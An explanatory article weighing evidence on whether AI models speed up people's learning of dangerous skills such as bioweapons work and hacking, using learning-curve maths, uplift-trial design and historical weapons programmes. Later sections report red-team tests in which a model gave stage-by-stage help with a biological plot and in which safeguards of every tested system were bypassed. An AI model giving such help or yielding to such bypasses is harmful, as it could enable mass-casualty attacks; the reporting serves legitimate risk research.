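# Does AI speed up the spread of harmful know-how? The learning-curve argument and its evidence

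## What the claim says and how learning is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain a technical subject to a beginner, lay out a plan and suggest why a step went wrong. People use them to learn subjects such as programming, cooking and statistics. The learning-curve argument holds that the same help shortens the time people need to acquire dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks or making weapons. A learning curve describes how a person's performance improves, or how the time per task falls, with practice. According to the argument, slow learning has protected the public because many people who wanted to do great harm never gained the skills to do it.

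AI companies and governments take the argument seriously enough to test it in experiments with volunteers. Companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions.

### The parts of the claim

Klempner (2026), who works on trust and safety at the company Alice, puts the argument strongly in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*. Klempner writes that AI models "compress years of academic and practical experience into hours of conversation", and sees the same shift in every field AI has touched. Klempner draws a comparison with "vibe coders", people who know little programming and get a working app by describing it to an AI model. The comparison is slightly awkward for a claim about learning, since a vibe coder can finish the app and still be unable to program.

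The learning-curve argument consists of four claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others. The first is that AI shortens the time it takes to become competent at a skill. The second is that it does so for harmful skills as well as others, even though AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and a person planning a crime can hardly practise in the open or ask a teacher. The third is that what holds in programming, where a computer reports an error within seconds, should also hold in a workshop or laboratory, where a mistake may stay hidden for days. The fourth is the conclusion that more people become able to do serious harm.

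The other three claims are not enough to establish that conclusion. The think tank CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an actor's resources to a ladder and the harmful outcome to a gate at some height. AI may add rungs such as explanations, code or plans, but the actor may still lack the materials, money or access to reach the gate. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, states a version of the conclusion. As quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it says AI can lower barriers of expertise, "allowing more actors to cause harm". But according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report also finds substantial uncertainty about how much real-world risk rises, given the practical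 obstacles to making biological and chemical weapons.

### Information, know-how and tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement is about what a learner lacks. A bread recipe, for example, contains information such as quantities, temperatures and times. Know-how is the ability to carry out the task, which here means baking a good loaf with whatever flour and oven are at hand. Part of that know-how is tacit knowledge, a skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from a teacher. An experienced baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough but would struggle to explain how.

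A beginner can already find a bread recipe on the internet. An AI model can also diagnose what went wrong when the beginner describes a dense, gummy loaf or sends a photograph of it, which used to take a teacher. The model still cannot give the beginner a feel for the dough. How much AI helps someone learn a dangerous task therefore depends a good deal on whether the task is mostly diagnosis or mostly manual skill, and that probably differs from task to task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the biological case, recommends that researchers measure five things separately: getting information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution, and recovering from failure.

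### The power law of practice

Psychologists have a standard formula for the learning curve. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, who had gone through many sets of data on tasks as different as making cigars and reading inverted text, proposed what they called the power law of practice:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(n) is the time the nth attempt takes, T(1) is the time the first takes, and b is the rate of learning. Each time the number of attempts doubles, the time per attempt falls by the same percentage, so early attempts bring larger improvements than later ones.

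In an invented example, a first attempt at a project takes 100 hours, competence means finishing in 25 hours, and b is 0.32, so each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the time by about 20%. The learner has to become four times as fast, and solving the formula for n gives 4^(1/0.32), or about 76 attempts. AI could halve the time of the first attempt, which would lower the whole curve, or it could make the learner improve faster from one attempt to the next, which would raise b.

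| | First attempt | b | Attempts until one takes 25 hours | Total hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 hours | 0.32 | about 76 | about 2,700 |
| AI halves the first attempt's time | 50 hours | 0.32 | about 9 | about 290 |
| AI raises the rate of learning | 100 hours | 0.42 | about 27 | about 1,060 |

At 40 hours a week, the learner without AI needs well over a year, the learner with the faster start about seven weeks, and the learner with the higher b about half a year. The faster start helps so much because a learner on the original curve needs about nine attempts to get from 100 hours down to 50, and then about 67 more to get from 50 to 25. A modest change in either T(1) or b can therefore greatly reduce the time needed, which is the mathematical core of the learning-curve argument. If each volunteer in a short experiment attempts a task only once, researchers can estimate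 the change in T(1) but learn nothing about b.

Real learning curves are less smooth than this. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009), a long-running study of a simple assembly task, found that the law was only a first approximation and that performance went through slumps and breakthroughs. In *Strategies in Skill Acquisition*, Anglim (2011) contrasted the smooth formula with the abrupt jumps that occur when people change their method, and judged that more than a century of research had produced no wholly satisfactory account of how practice reduces the time a task takes. An AI tutor that suggested a better method at the right moment would produce such a jump, and a fitted value of b would describe it badly.

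The formula also assumes that people keep going, but many give up. Klempner proposes that each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles, about half of the would-be attackers drop out. If effort is measured in hours of practice, cutting the total from 2,700 to 290 would leave about nine times as many people still trying at the end. Klempner gives no data for this rule, so the ninefold figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that AI could matter as much by keeping people from quitting as by making them faster.

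Other tasks, such as picking a lock, either succeed or fail. T(n) has no obvious meaning for a failed attempt, so the useful measure for these tasks is the chance of success. Suppose a project has ten steps and allows no second tries. A novice, meaning a person with little or no training in the task, who gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the whole project about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, that rises to about 35%. Small improvements at each step can add up, but a single step on which AI doesn't help can keep the overall chance of success near zero.

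### Learning or substitution

The learner in the table whose ninth attempt takes 25 hours with AI may have learned from the AI or may only be relying on it. Taking the AI away would help show which. If the person has absorbed what the AI explained, the next attempt might still take about 25 hours. This lasting gain is a learning effect. If the AI was simply doing half the work each time, the person is still on the original curve, and an attempt at that stage takes about 50 hours without it. This is substitution, where the AI performs some or all of the task, so the person never needs the skill. Timing attempts made with AI can't distinguish the two cases, because both take 25 hours.

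The distinction is older than chatbots. Salomon (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, observed that some changes in performance occur only while a person is using a computer, while others are more general and last longer. *Generativism* (2026), a paper on learning theory, says chatbots make the two harder to separate because a student can now hand in essays or code that look just like the work of someone who understands the subject.

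Education researchers have often failed to guard against this. *The Wrong Test* (2026), an essay on how educators measure learning, re-examines a review by Deng and colleagues of experiments with ChatGPT. Of the 51 studies behind the review's estimate of performance, nine allowed students to use ChatGPT during the test, 33 did not report whether they allowed it, and only nine clearly prohibited it. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2025), by Yan, Greiff and colleagues, warns that when students can use a chatbot during a test, good marks may reflect the quality of its output rather than anything the students learned.

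Two study designs give better evidence about learning. The first tests people again without the AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then gave all of them unaided tests immediately afterwards and a week later. The second design also tests the AI alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and the AI models alone. If the models alone score as well as the novices who use them, the novices are probably adding little. This comparison can suggest that the AI is substituting for the novices' own skill, but it cannot show what they would remember afterwards.

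Whether an attacker learned anything matters for prevention, though not to the victim. A company can close the account of someone who depends on its AI, but it cannot take back a skill. Closing accounts does not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's supervision. Substitution becomes more common as AI systems come to work as agents, carrying out many steps by themselves with tools such as a command line.

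### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is the usual word for how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, typically the internet. Researchers prefer to measure it with a randomised controlled trial, in which they assign people to groups at random so that they can attribute a difference in results to the AI. They have run such trials in biology and hacking. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts about 16 studies of this general type, in fields from biosecurity to education. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials, and the median study had 110 participants.

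The comparison group should have internet access because a would-be attacker has it. Without such a group, researchers would credit the AI with information that participants could have found through an ordinary search. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) gives the example of a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT in which students got information about dangerous pathogens from a chatbot. Policymakers and journalists took notice, but the exercise had no group working with Google, so it could not show that the chatbot made any difference.

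Keeping that group free of AI has become difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. If AI helps at all, this exposure makes the measured uplift too small. A company may reasonably ask what its new model adds to the models people already have, but if each release is compared only with the one before it, every increase can look minor while the total grows large. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Because the learning-curve argument concerns AI as a whole, the internet without AI remains the better baseline for it, even though fewer and fewer people use the internet that way.

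Researchers also report uplift in different units, and the choice can change the impression completely. The three trials in this table are invented.

| Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well | Difference | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 percentage points | 3.0 |
| 10% | 30% | 20 percentage points | 3.0 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 percentage points | 1.3 |

The difference in success rates, multiplied by the number of people who try, gives the number of additional people who would succeed. The ratio shows how many times larger the group of successful people becomes, and it is undefined when nobody in the internet group succeeds. Time saved is a third measure and the closest to a learning curve, but researchers can usually time only the people who finish. If AI helps weaker participants finish, their slow times may hide the benefit.

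Some papers use odds, which are easy to misread. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% would have succeeded with AI, or 3.4 times as many. If half had succeeded, the figure with AI would be about 82%, which is less than twice as many.

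Some trials report uplift as a ratio of scores. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the AI company Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.82 times for its model Claude Opus 4 in trials with experts, and 1.97 times for the later Opus 4.5, just under the threshold of 2 it had set in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 2.53 times for Opus 4, from another controlled trial. Both figures for Opus 4 can be right because they come from different tests. A ratio is hard to interpret without knowing who took part, what they attempted and how the graders scored it.

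Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has applied it to the gain of one model over an earlier one. The guidelines ask researchers to name the population, the task, the comparison and the period, and to report the size of the effect with its margin of error. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that uplift studies should abandon formal hypothesis tests and describe closely how AI changes what people do. Close description may well be the better way to detect a novice copying steps without understanding them, but a regulator could not use it to determine how large the effect is.

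### Three positions

People who study these questions disagree more about where the main danger lies than about definitions. Some hold that AI speeds up harmful learning generally. Brent and McKelvey (2025) support them in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* by disputing that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier to biological weapons. Others hold that practical skill still stops most people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes a view close to this, arguing that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while expertise and physical execution continue to limit them. Still others think that novices' learning is the wrong thing to watch, because AI can operate specialist tools by itself and can make capable people more dangerous. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry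 body, includes both possibilities among the risks.

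## The case that AI speeds up harmful learning in every field

People who hold this view think mass-casualty attacks are rare because few people have the skill to carry them out. Klempner observes that anyone can want to kill many people, but doing it takes expertise. Proponents expect AI to supply that expertise in many fields at about the same time, because the same model can explain chemistry, biology and programming.

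The worry is common among AI researchers. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of the researchers who answered had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The survey did not separate how likely they thought this was from how bad it would be, and most AI researchers have no special knowledge of what it takes to make a virus.

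### From "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to chatbots

The computer designer Bill Joy made the argument before chatbots, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), which contrasted twentieth-century weapons with the twenty-first-century technologies of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy argued that the newer technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, calling the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication would make it worse, because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can multiply.

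The word "alone" matters a great deal, because making a weapon may also take hands-on skill and working equipment, which an explanation does not supply.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took up Joy's essay and argued that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. In his view, someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. He argued that AI would "break the correlation between ability and motive" by lifting a "disturbed loner" to the level of a trained virologist. Amodei made a narrower claim about the models of the time. He wrote that without safeguards they were probably getting close to being able to help someone with a degree in engineering or a science other than biology through the whole process of making a biological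 weapon.

An invented example shows why, on this view, even a little help from AI could matter. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 100 want to cause mass death and 10,000 have the skill to do it. If the motive and the skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.01. If skilled people were only a tenth as likely as others to have the motive, it would be 0.001. If AI then gave the skill to one in every hundred people with the motive, the expected number would rise from 0.001 to about 1, a thousandfold increase.

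An effect that small would be hard to find in an experiment. The median uplift study that Paskov and colleagues examined had 110 participants. If half of them used AI and each had a 1% chance of succeeding because of it, the chance of seeing even one such success would be about 42%. So a trial in which every novice fails is weaker evidence against the argument than it may seem. But the conclusion depends on the 1% figure, which nobody has measured.

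*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, an early attempt to show the danger with actual chatbots. The participants were students and instructors without graduate training in science, in three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour, one computer and a choice of chatbots, including GPT-4, to find out whether the chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested that people without the skills could hire someone who had them. Hiring someone is a substitute for learning the skills, and no participant became better at laboratory work during the hour.

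Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". Their exercise supports a much weaker claim. The students did not try to carry out a protocol, or even have time to ask a chatbot to walk them through one. They could also use search engines on their own devices, and the researchers kept no detailed records, so it is hard to tell what the chatbots contributed. Soice and colleagues also conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to a pandemic. They attributed this mainly to how little the public knew about which viruses would reliably cause one. If so, the main barrier in 2023 was a gap in published science, which chatbots that taught existing knowledge could not fill.

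By 2026 the models had improved a great deal and the claims had become stronger. Klempner's essay, published on the website of the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, draws on tests that the company Alice ran that February. Testers played a lone individual planning an attack, and specialists with doctorates in chemistry and biology judged whether the answers were both highly unsafe and usable. In one 54-page conversation, a model gave detailed help with every stage of a biological plot. Klempner does not give the number of conversations or the share that produced dangerous answers. Because the specialists were judging text, their verdict is good evidence of what a person can get from a model if they persist, but much weaker evidence of what that person could then do.

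The most widely endorsed version of this case is also the most cautious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches alone, and can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. They report that some experts therefore think AI makes biological or chemical weapons "somewhat easier" to develop. This is far weaker than Klempner's claim about years of experience compressed into hours, and is not by itself a reason to accept that claim.

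### How the help would work

AI could help a would-be attacker in the same ways that it helps someone restore an old motorcycle. The information the restorer needs may be scattered across a workshop manual, a few magazine articles and twenty years of forum posts. A chatbot combines these sources into an answer, while a search engine only lists them. The chatbot can then explain the answer in plain language and put the steps in order, so that the restorer checks the ignition before rebuilding the carburettor.

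A chatbot can also answer questions about a person's own situation, such as the particular engine and tools they have. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that it may also tell users things they did not know to ask about. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also had a biological programme. By one account, that programme failed partly because its lead scientist, a trained virologist, missed a basic distinction in microbiology. ChatGPT readily explained the distinction when Sandbrink tried it in June 2023. Sandbrink adds that the cult had other reasons for failing, so a chatbot might only have moved it on to the next problem.

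All of this follows fairly directly from what models can do. Researchers can test these abilities without involving a learner, by asking a model for an explanation or a plan and having specialists grade it.

Diagnosis is harder to judge. A manual cannot tell its reader why an attempt failed, and Klempner thinks a model often can. Amodei compares this help to technical support that talks someone who knows little about computers through a complicated repair by telephone, except that it would go on for weeks or months. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows the difficulty, because technical support works when the caller can see the error message and read it out. A beginner who doesn't notice that something has gone wrong will not ask about it, and one who describes the wrong symptom may get good advice about a different fault. Specialists can grade a model's diagnoses, but only a trial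 with beginners can show how often beginners describe the problem correctly.

Help with persistence depends even more on who is being helped. Each failure adds to the effort, and in Klempner's account AI keeps a plot alive by preventing failures. Klempner's dropout rule has no data behind it, and Amodei, on the same side of the argument, concedes a serious objection. A process lasting months may take patience "that most disturbed individuals simply don't have", even with an AI to guide them. Amodei's answer is that ideological terrorists often do have it, and that the motive for mass killing "only has to materialize once". That is a fair reply, but the original worry was about a loner without discipline. A patient and committed terrorist might have learned the skill anyway, so AI would probably save that person time without creating a new attacker.

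Sandbrink suggests that chatbots could also lead more groups to attempt a difficult feat by making it look achievable, which would raise the chance that one of them succeeds.

Finally, AI could remove a plotter's need to recruit an expert, who may refuse or go to the police. Sandbrink notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, and probably terrorist groups too. Klempner cites a study of lone actors between 1990 and 2012 in which 52.9% were socially isolated. A chatbot could serve as a mentor or partner for such people.

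However, people who seek harmful help from a chatbot that runs on a company's computers risk exposure. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies use AI to detect and block accounts that they associate with known malicious actors. People can avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model privately. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. For hacking at least, then, people who want to avoid monitoring have to wait well under a year for an open-weight model that matches the newest closed one. Tests of models can't show whether the fear of exposure has stopped many plots.

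### Why holders expect the effect in many fields

The same general-purpose model can teach both biology and programming, so when it gets better at reasoning through long problems, it tends to improve in both. Bengio and colleagues cite a recent example in which performance rose sharply in mathematics, software engineering and science after developers began letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. Amodei thinks biology is the most frightening case, though he extends the argument to any field where great destruction is possible but currently takes a high level of skill.

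The best public evidence for this broad improvement is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute gave models questions and practical tasks, and compared their results either with those of people with doctorates or with the experience a human would need to do the same tasks.

| Type of task | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
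|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts (2022) | up to 60% above experts |
| Troubleshooting laboratory experiments | first model to beat experts (mid-2024) | almost 90% above experts |
| Hacking, apprentice level (under a year's experience) | under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% success |
| Hacking, expert level (typically over 10 years' experience) | no successes | first successes |
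| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% success (late 2023) | over 40% success |

The comparisons with experts need care because they are relative to the experts' own scores. The experts scored only 38% on the biology questions, which the institute had made deliberately hard, so a model 60% above them scored about 61%. On biology troubleshooting the experts scored 44%, and a model almost 90% above that would score a little over 80%. These are still large leads. By mid-2025, models had also overtaken experts on troubleshooting questions that included photographs like those a novice might take of a contaminated dish. In a separate virology test, OpenAI's o3 model also beat 94% of specialists.

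AI models have improved at hacking since the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 trends report, which found that they still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages in a row. By May 2026, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, two models had completed one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. The institute had not published a second edition of the trends report by late November 2026, but it had revised one of its main estimates. In 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shortens the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means the length grows nearly sixfold a year rather than nearly threefold. It adds that two newer models had exceeded both trends.

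These results are strong evidence that models are improving in several dangerous fields at once. But most come from tests of models working alone, and the learning-curve argument is about people. In hacking, where a model can complete an expert's task unaided, the results support the fear of more attackers but aren't evidence that people learn faster.

The UK AI Security Institute has two findings about beginners. In the protocol-writing result that CSIS cites, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of success than those without it. The margin of error runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but participants only had to write a plan, not carry it out. In the institute's internal laboratory studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This fits the argument, but keen participants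 may both ask more questions and work more carefully. The institute gave no success rate for a comparison group, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The claim about "every field" also goes beyond what has been tested. The trends report covers chemistry, biology and hacking, but has no comparable results for explosives or missiles. Bengio and colleagues observe that testers have given even chemical risks less attention than biological ones. They also describe AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that models excel at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. In February 2026 they listed reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks among the weaknesses, and workshop tasks constantly require both. General improvement is a good reason to expect AI to give some help in an untested field, but it doesn't show how much.

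Safeguards also vary between fields, and this variation supports the argument. Companies have concentrated their strongest defences on biology. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but doing so for biological requests took more than seven hours of expert work on one well-defended model, compared with ten minutes on a model released six months earlier. It found that safeguards had improved much less outside biology. A model may therefore give the least help with biology, the subject that worries people most, and more help with subjects its developer has guarded less.

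### The reply that the information was already public

Sceptics have said since 2023 that a chatbot only repeats what anyone could find with a search engine. People who think AI speeds up harmful learning in every field answer this in two quite different ways.

Klempner accepts that the information is often online but says it was never the main obstacle. Manuals and scientific papers have always circulated, and nearly half of lone actors already consult them. On this account, those readers lack help in acting on what they have read. This reply to the objection is strong because researchers can test it. If it is right, people with the internet and a chatbot should do better than people with the internet alone.

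Amodei argues that certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how could never be found on Google, and that by the end of 2023 models were going beyond it on parts of the process. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The published figures of about that size, such as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, are ratios of scores on test tasks, and a doubled score need not mean a doubled chance of making a weapon. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. One recent study, which they credit to Anthropic, found substantial help compared with the internet alone. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they used small groups of participants and models that soon went out of date.

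Amodei's reply, unlike Klempner's, raises the question of where a model that learned largely from text would have got the practical know-how if it was never on the internet. The answer depends partly on what is meant by tacit knowledge. Sandbrink distinguishes bodily skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, from two other kinds: small adjustments that laboratories could write down but rarely do, and knowledge that emerges only when specialists from several fields work together. A model might piece together the adjustments from hints in many documents, and it can draw on many specialisms at once. Sandbrink expects that bodily skill "may remain largely untouched".

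## The case that practical skill still limits most people

The sceptics start from Sandbrink's exception for bodily skill. They argue that people learn to make weapons by practising, finding out what went wrong and working beside someone who already knows how, and that a chatbot can't replace much of that. Their main evidence is a series of weapons programmes that struggled despite having money, documents and trained scientists. Those programmes ran before chatbots existed, so they can't show how much of the difficulty AI would have removed.

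### Nuclear weapons and "uninvention"

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues, against the common view, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". It holds that weapons designers rely on tacit knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it, as well as on textbook physics. If the designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would still have the physics and the documents but would have to repeat much of the original trial and error.

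The wartime American project that built the first bombs supports them fairly well. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the design. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a friend that putting a bomb together would be easy once they had the nuclear material. Less than three years after the first plans for the laboratory, its technical staff numbered around 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article. Many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

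Countries that tried to copy the American bomb had trouble too. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the Soviet Union took four years, slightly longer than the Americans, even though it had a detailed description of the design from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on it. The comparison is imperfect because both countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken.

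MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs did not replace human judgement. They may have had a motive, since the need for judgement was an argument against banning nuclear tests, but colleagues who favoured a ban did not dispute the claim. One interviewee recalled that staff grew more confident in their calculations during a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, and said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". A later test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. A novice using a chatbot is in a similar position, because nobody experienced is there to question its confident answers.

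Iraq is the nearest thing to a test of whether a country can make up for a lack of practical skill by buying equipment. It began its nuclear programme in the mid-1970s, collected the published science thoroughly and bought much of the specialised equipment it needed from Western companies, but still had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this to a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the programme's most promising source of nuclear material. A group can also acquire an AI model without hiring skilled staff, but unlike purchased equipment, a model can answer questions about how to use the equipment.

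MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their argument by accepting that later programmes gain from knowing the task is possible, and that civilian industries teach some of the same skills. They also could not rule out that someone prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. This last concession matters a great deal for the debate about AI, because a small group planning one crude attack needs much less than a government that wants a reliable arsenal.

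### The Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made this argument about biology in the most detail, drawing on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a programme can gather the right information and experts and still fail, because success also depends on how people organise and manage the work.

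The best example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received extensive written instructions and samples from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but took five years to start production. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the instructions to local equipment and conditions took another three years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. This is strong evidence that documents alone were not enough, since the plant had the designers' own instructions and a government's resources.

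Civilian expertise did not transfer easily either. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, describes another Soviet institute that recruited leading civilian virologists in the 1970s. The virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they understood their materials well enough.

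Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks teams hold some of this knowledge collectively. Each member knows a part, and when the team breaks up, much of it is lost. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. She supported the policy at first, but came to believe that in some institutes it had kept dangerous teams together and their skills fresh.

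Iraq's biological programme employed scientists whose training did not match the work, including a cancer specialist. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the government also replaced competent people with loyal ones because it feared leaks. Secrecy kept staff from learning what their colleagues knew, so someone stuck on a problem might not know that a colleague had already solved it.

AI might reduce poor management, which is a different obstacle from a lack of tacit knowledge. Sandbrink and Klempner suggest that a plotter with a chatbot may need fewer colleagues. Sceptics reply that a person with fewer colleagues also has fewer people to learn from. The Iraqi case is therefore better evidence that secret programmes learn slowly than that AI could not help them.

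### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the most important non-state case. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* reports that the Japanese cult had more than $1 billion in assets and about 50,000 members, most of them in Russia. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and had about two dozen properties in Japan. The head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

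Between 1990 and 1993 the cult produced large quantities of what it hoped were biological weapons and released them in and around Tokyo. The releases do not seem to have harmed anyone. Cult members accidentally exposed themselves without falling ill, including one who fell into a production tank and nearly drowned. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never obtained dangerous organisms. It also had trouble with contamination and with spreading what it made.

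The cult's chemical programme, by contrast, killed 20 people and made thousands ill in nerve gas attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary whose team interviewed former cult members, explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while someone with the right training in chemistry can "follow the recipe". If Danzig is right, the need for practical skill is a weaker barrier in some fields than in others, and the sceptics cannot assume that their conclusion about biology holds in other fields.

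It is hard to say how much of the biological failure was due to missing skill, because the cult was also careless. It tested one product on mice, saw no effect and sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. Its leaders exaggerated their progress to please the founder, Shoko Asahara, who came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek concludes that the bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be less inept. A chatbot could have explained the mouse results, but people who ignore their own tests may well ignore a chatbot's advice too.

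Bleek also points out that the cult had several independent problems, any one of which would probably have stopped it. But a general-purpose model could have advised on all of them, which a single new recruit could not have done. It would have helped most with problems caused by ignorance, such as using the wrong organism, and least with those caused by a lack of hands-on practice. Nobody knows how many of the cult's problems were of each kind.

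### Can someone write the skill down?

Instructions leave things out partly because experts don't notice everything they do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of measuring the quality of sapphire by hanging the crystal from a greased thread. Soviet scientists reported such good measurements during the Cold War that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. Then a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory the method. He ran the thread behind his ear or under his nose to coat it with oil from his skin, instead of using animal grease. The British scientists needed about a year of practice to match his results.

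Both sides can use this story. The trick fits in one sentence, and now that someone has written it down, a chatbot can pass it on to anyone who asks. But after hearing the trick, it still took a year of practice to get the result.

Brent and McKelvey draw the first lesson. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that they break tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model can put the guidance for each into words. Their main historical example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but learned from the internet how to build a large bomb, solving practical problems as he went. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the instructions accurate.

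Breivik is a counterexample to the idea that a person needs a teacher. He is less helpful as evidence about biology, because explosives are not alive and Danzig's contrast between chemistry and bacteria may apply. Brent and McKelvey reply that his work was more complex than handling animal viruses, but a task can have few steps and still require practised manual skill. Breivik also succeeded without a chatbot, which suggests that a persistent person could already get past the barrier but doesn't show how many more could do so with AI. The virology dialogues provide accurate instructions, but the Soviet plant in Kazakhstan already had those, and they were not enough.

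Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Brent and McKelvey's approach covers only the tacit knowledge that people can put into words, and leaves out skills that are unconscious or that belong to a team or to the way an organisation works. This is a good objection to the claim that tacit knowledge is no barrier, but a weaker one to the claim that the barrier is getting lower. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that people turn tacit skills into written procedures and build them into machines.

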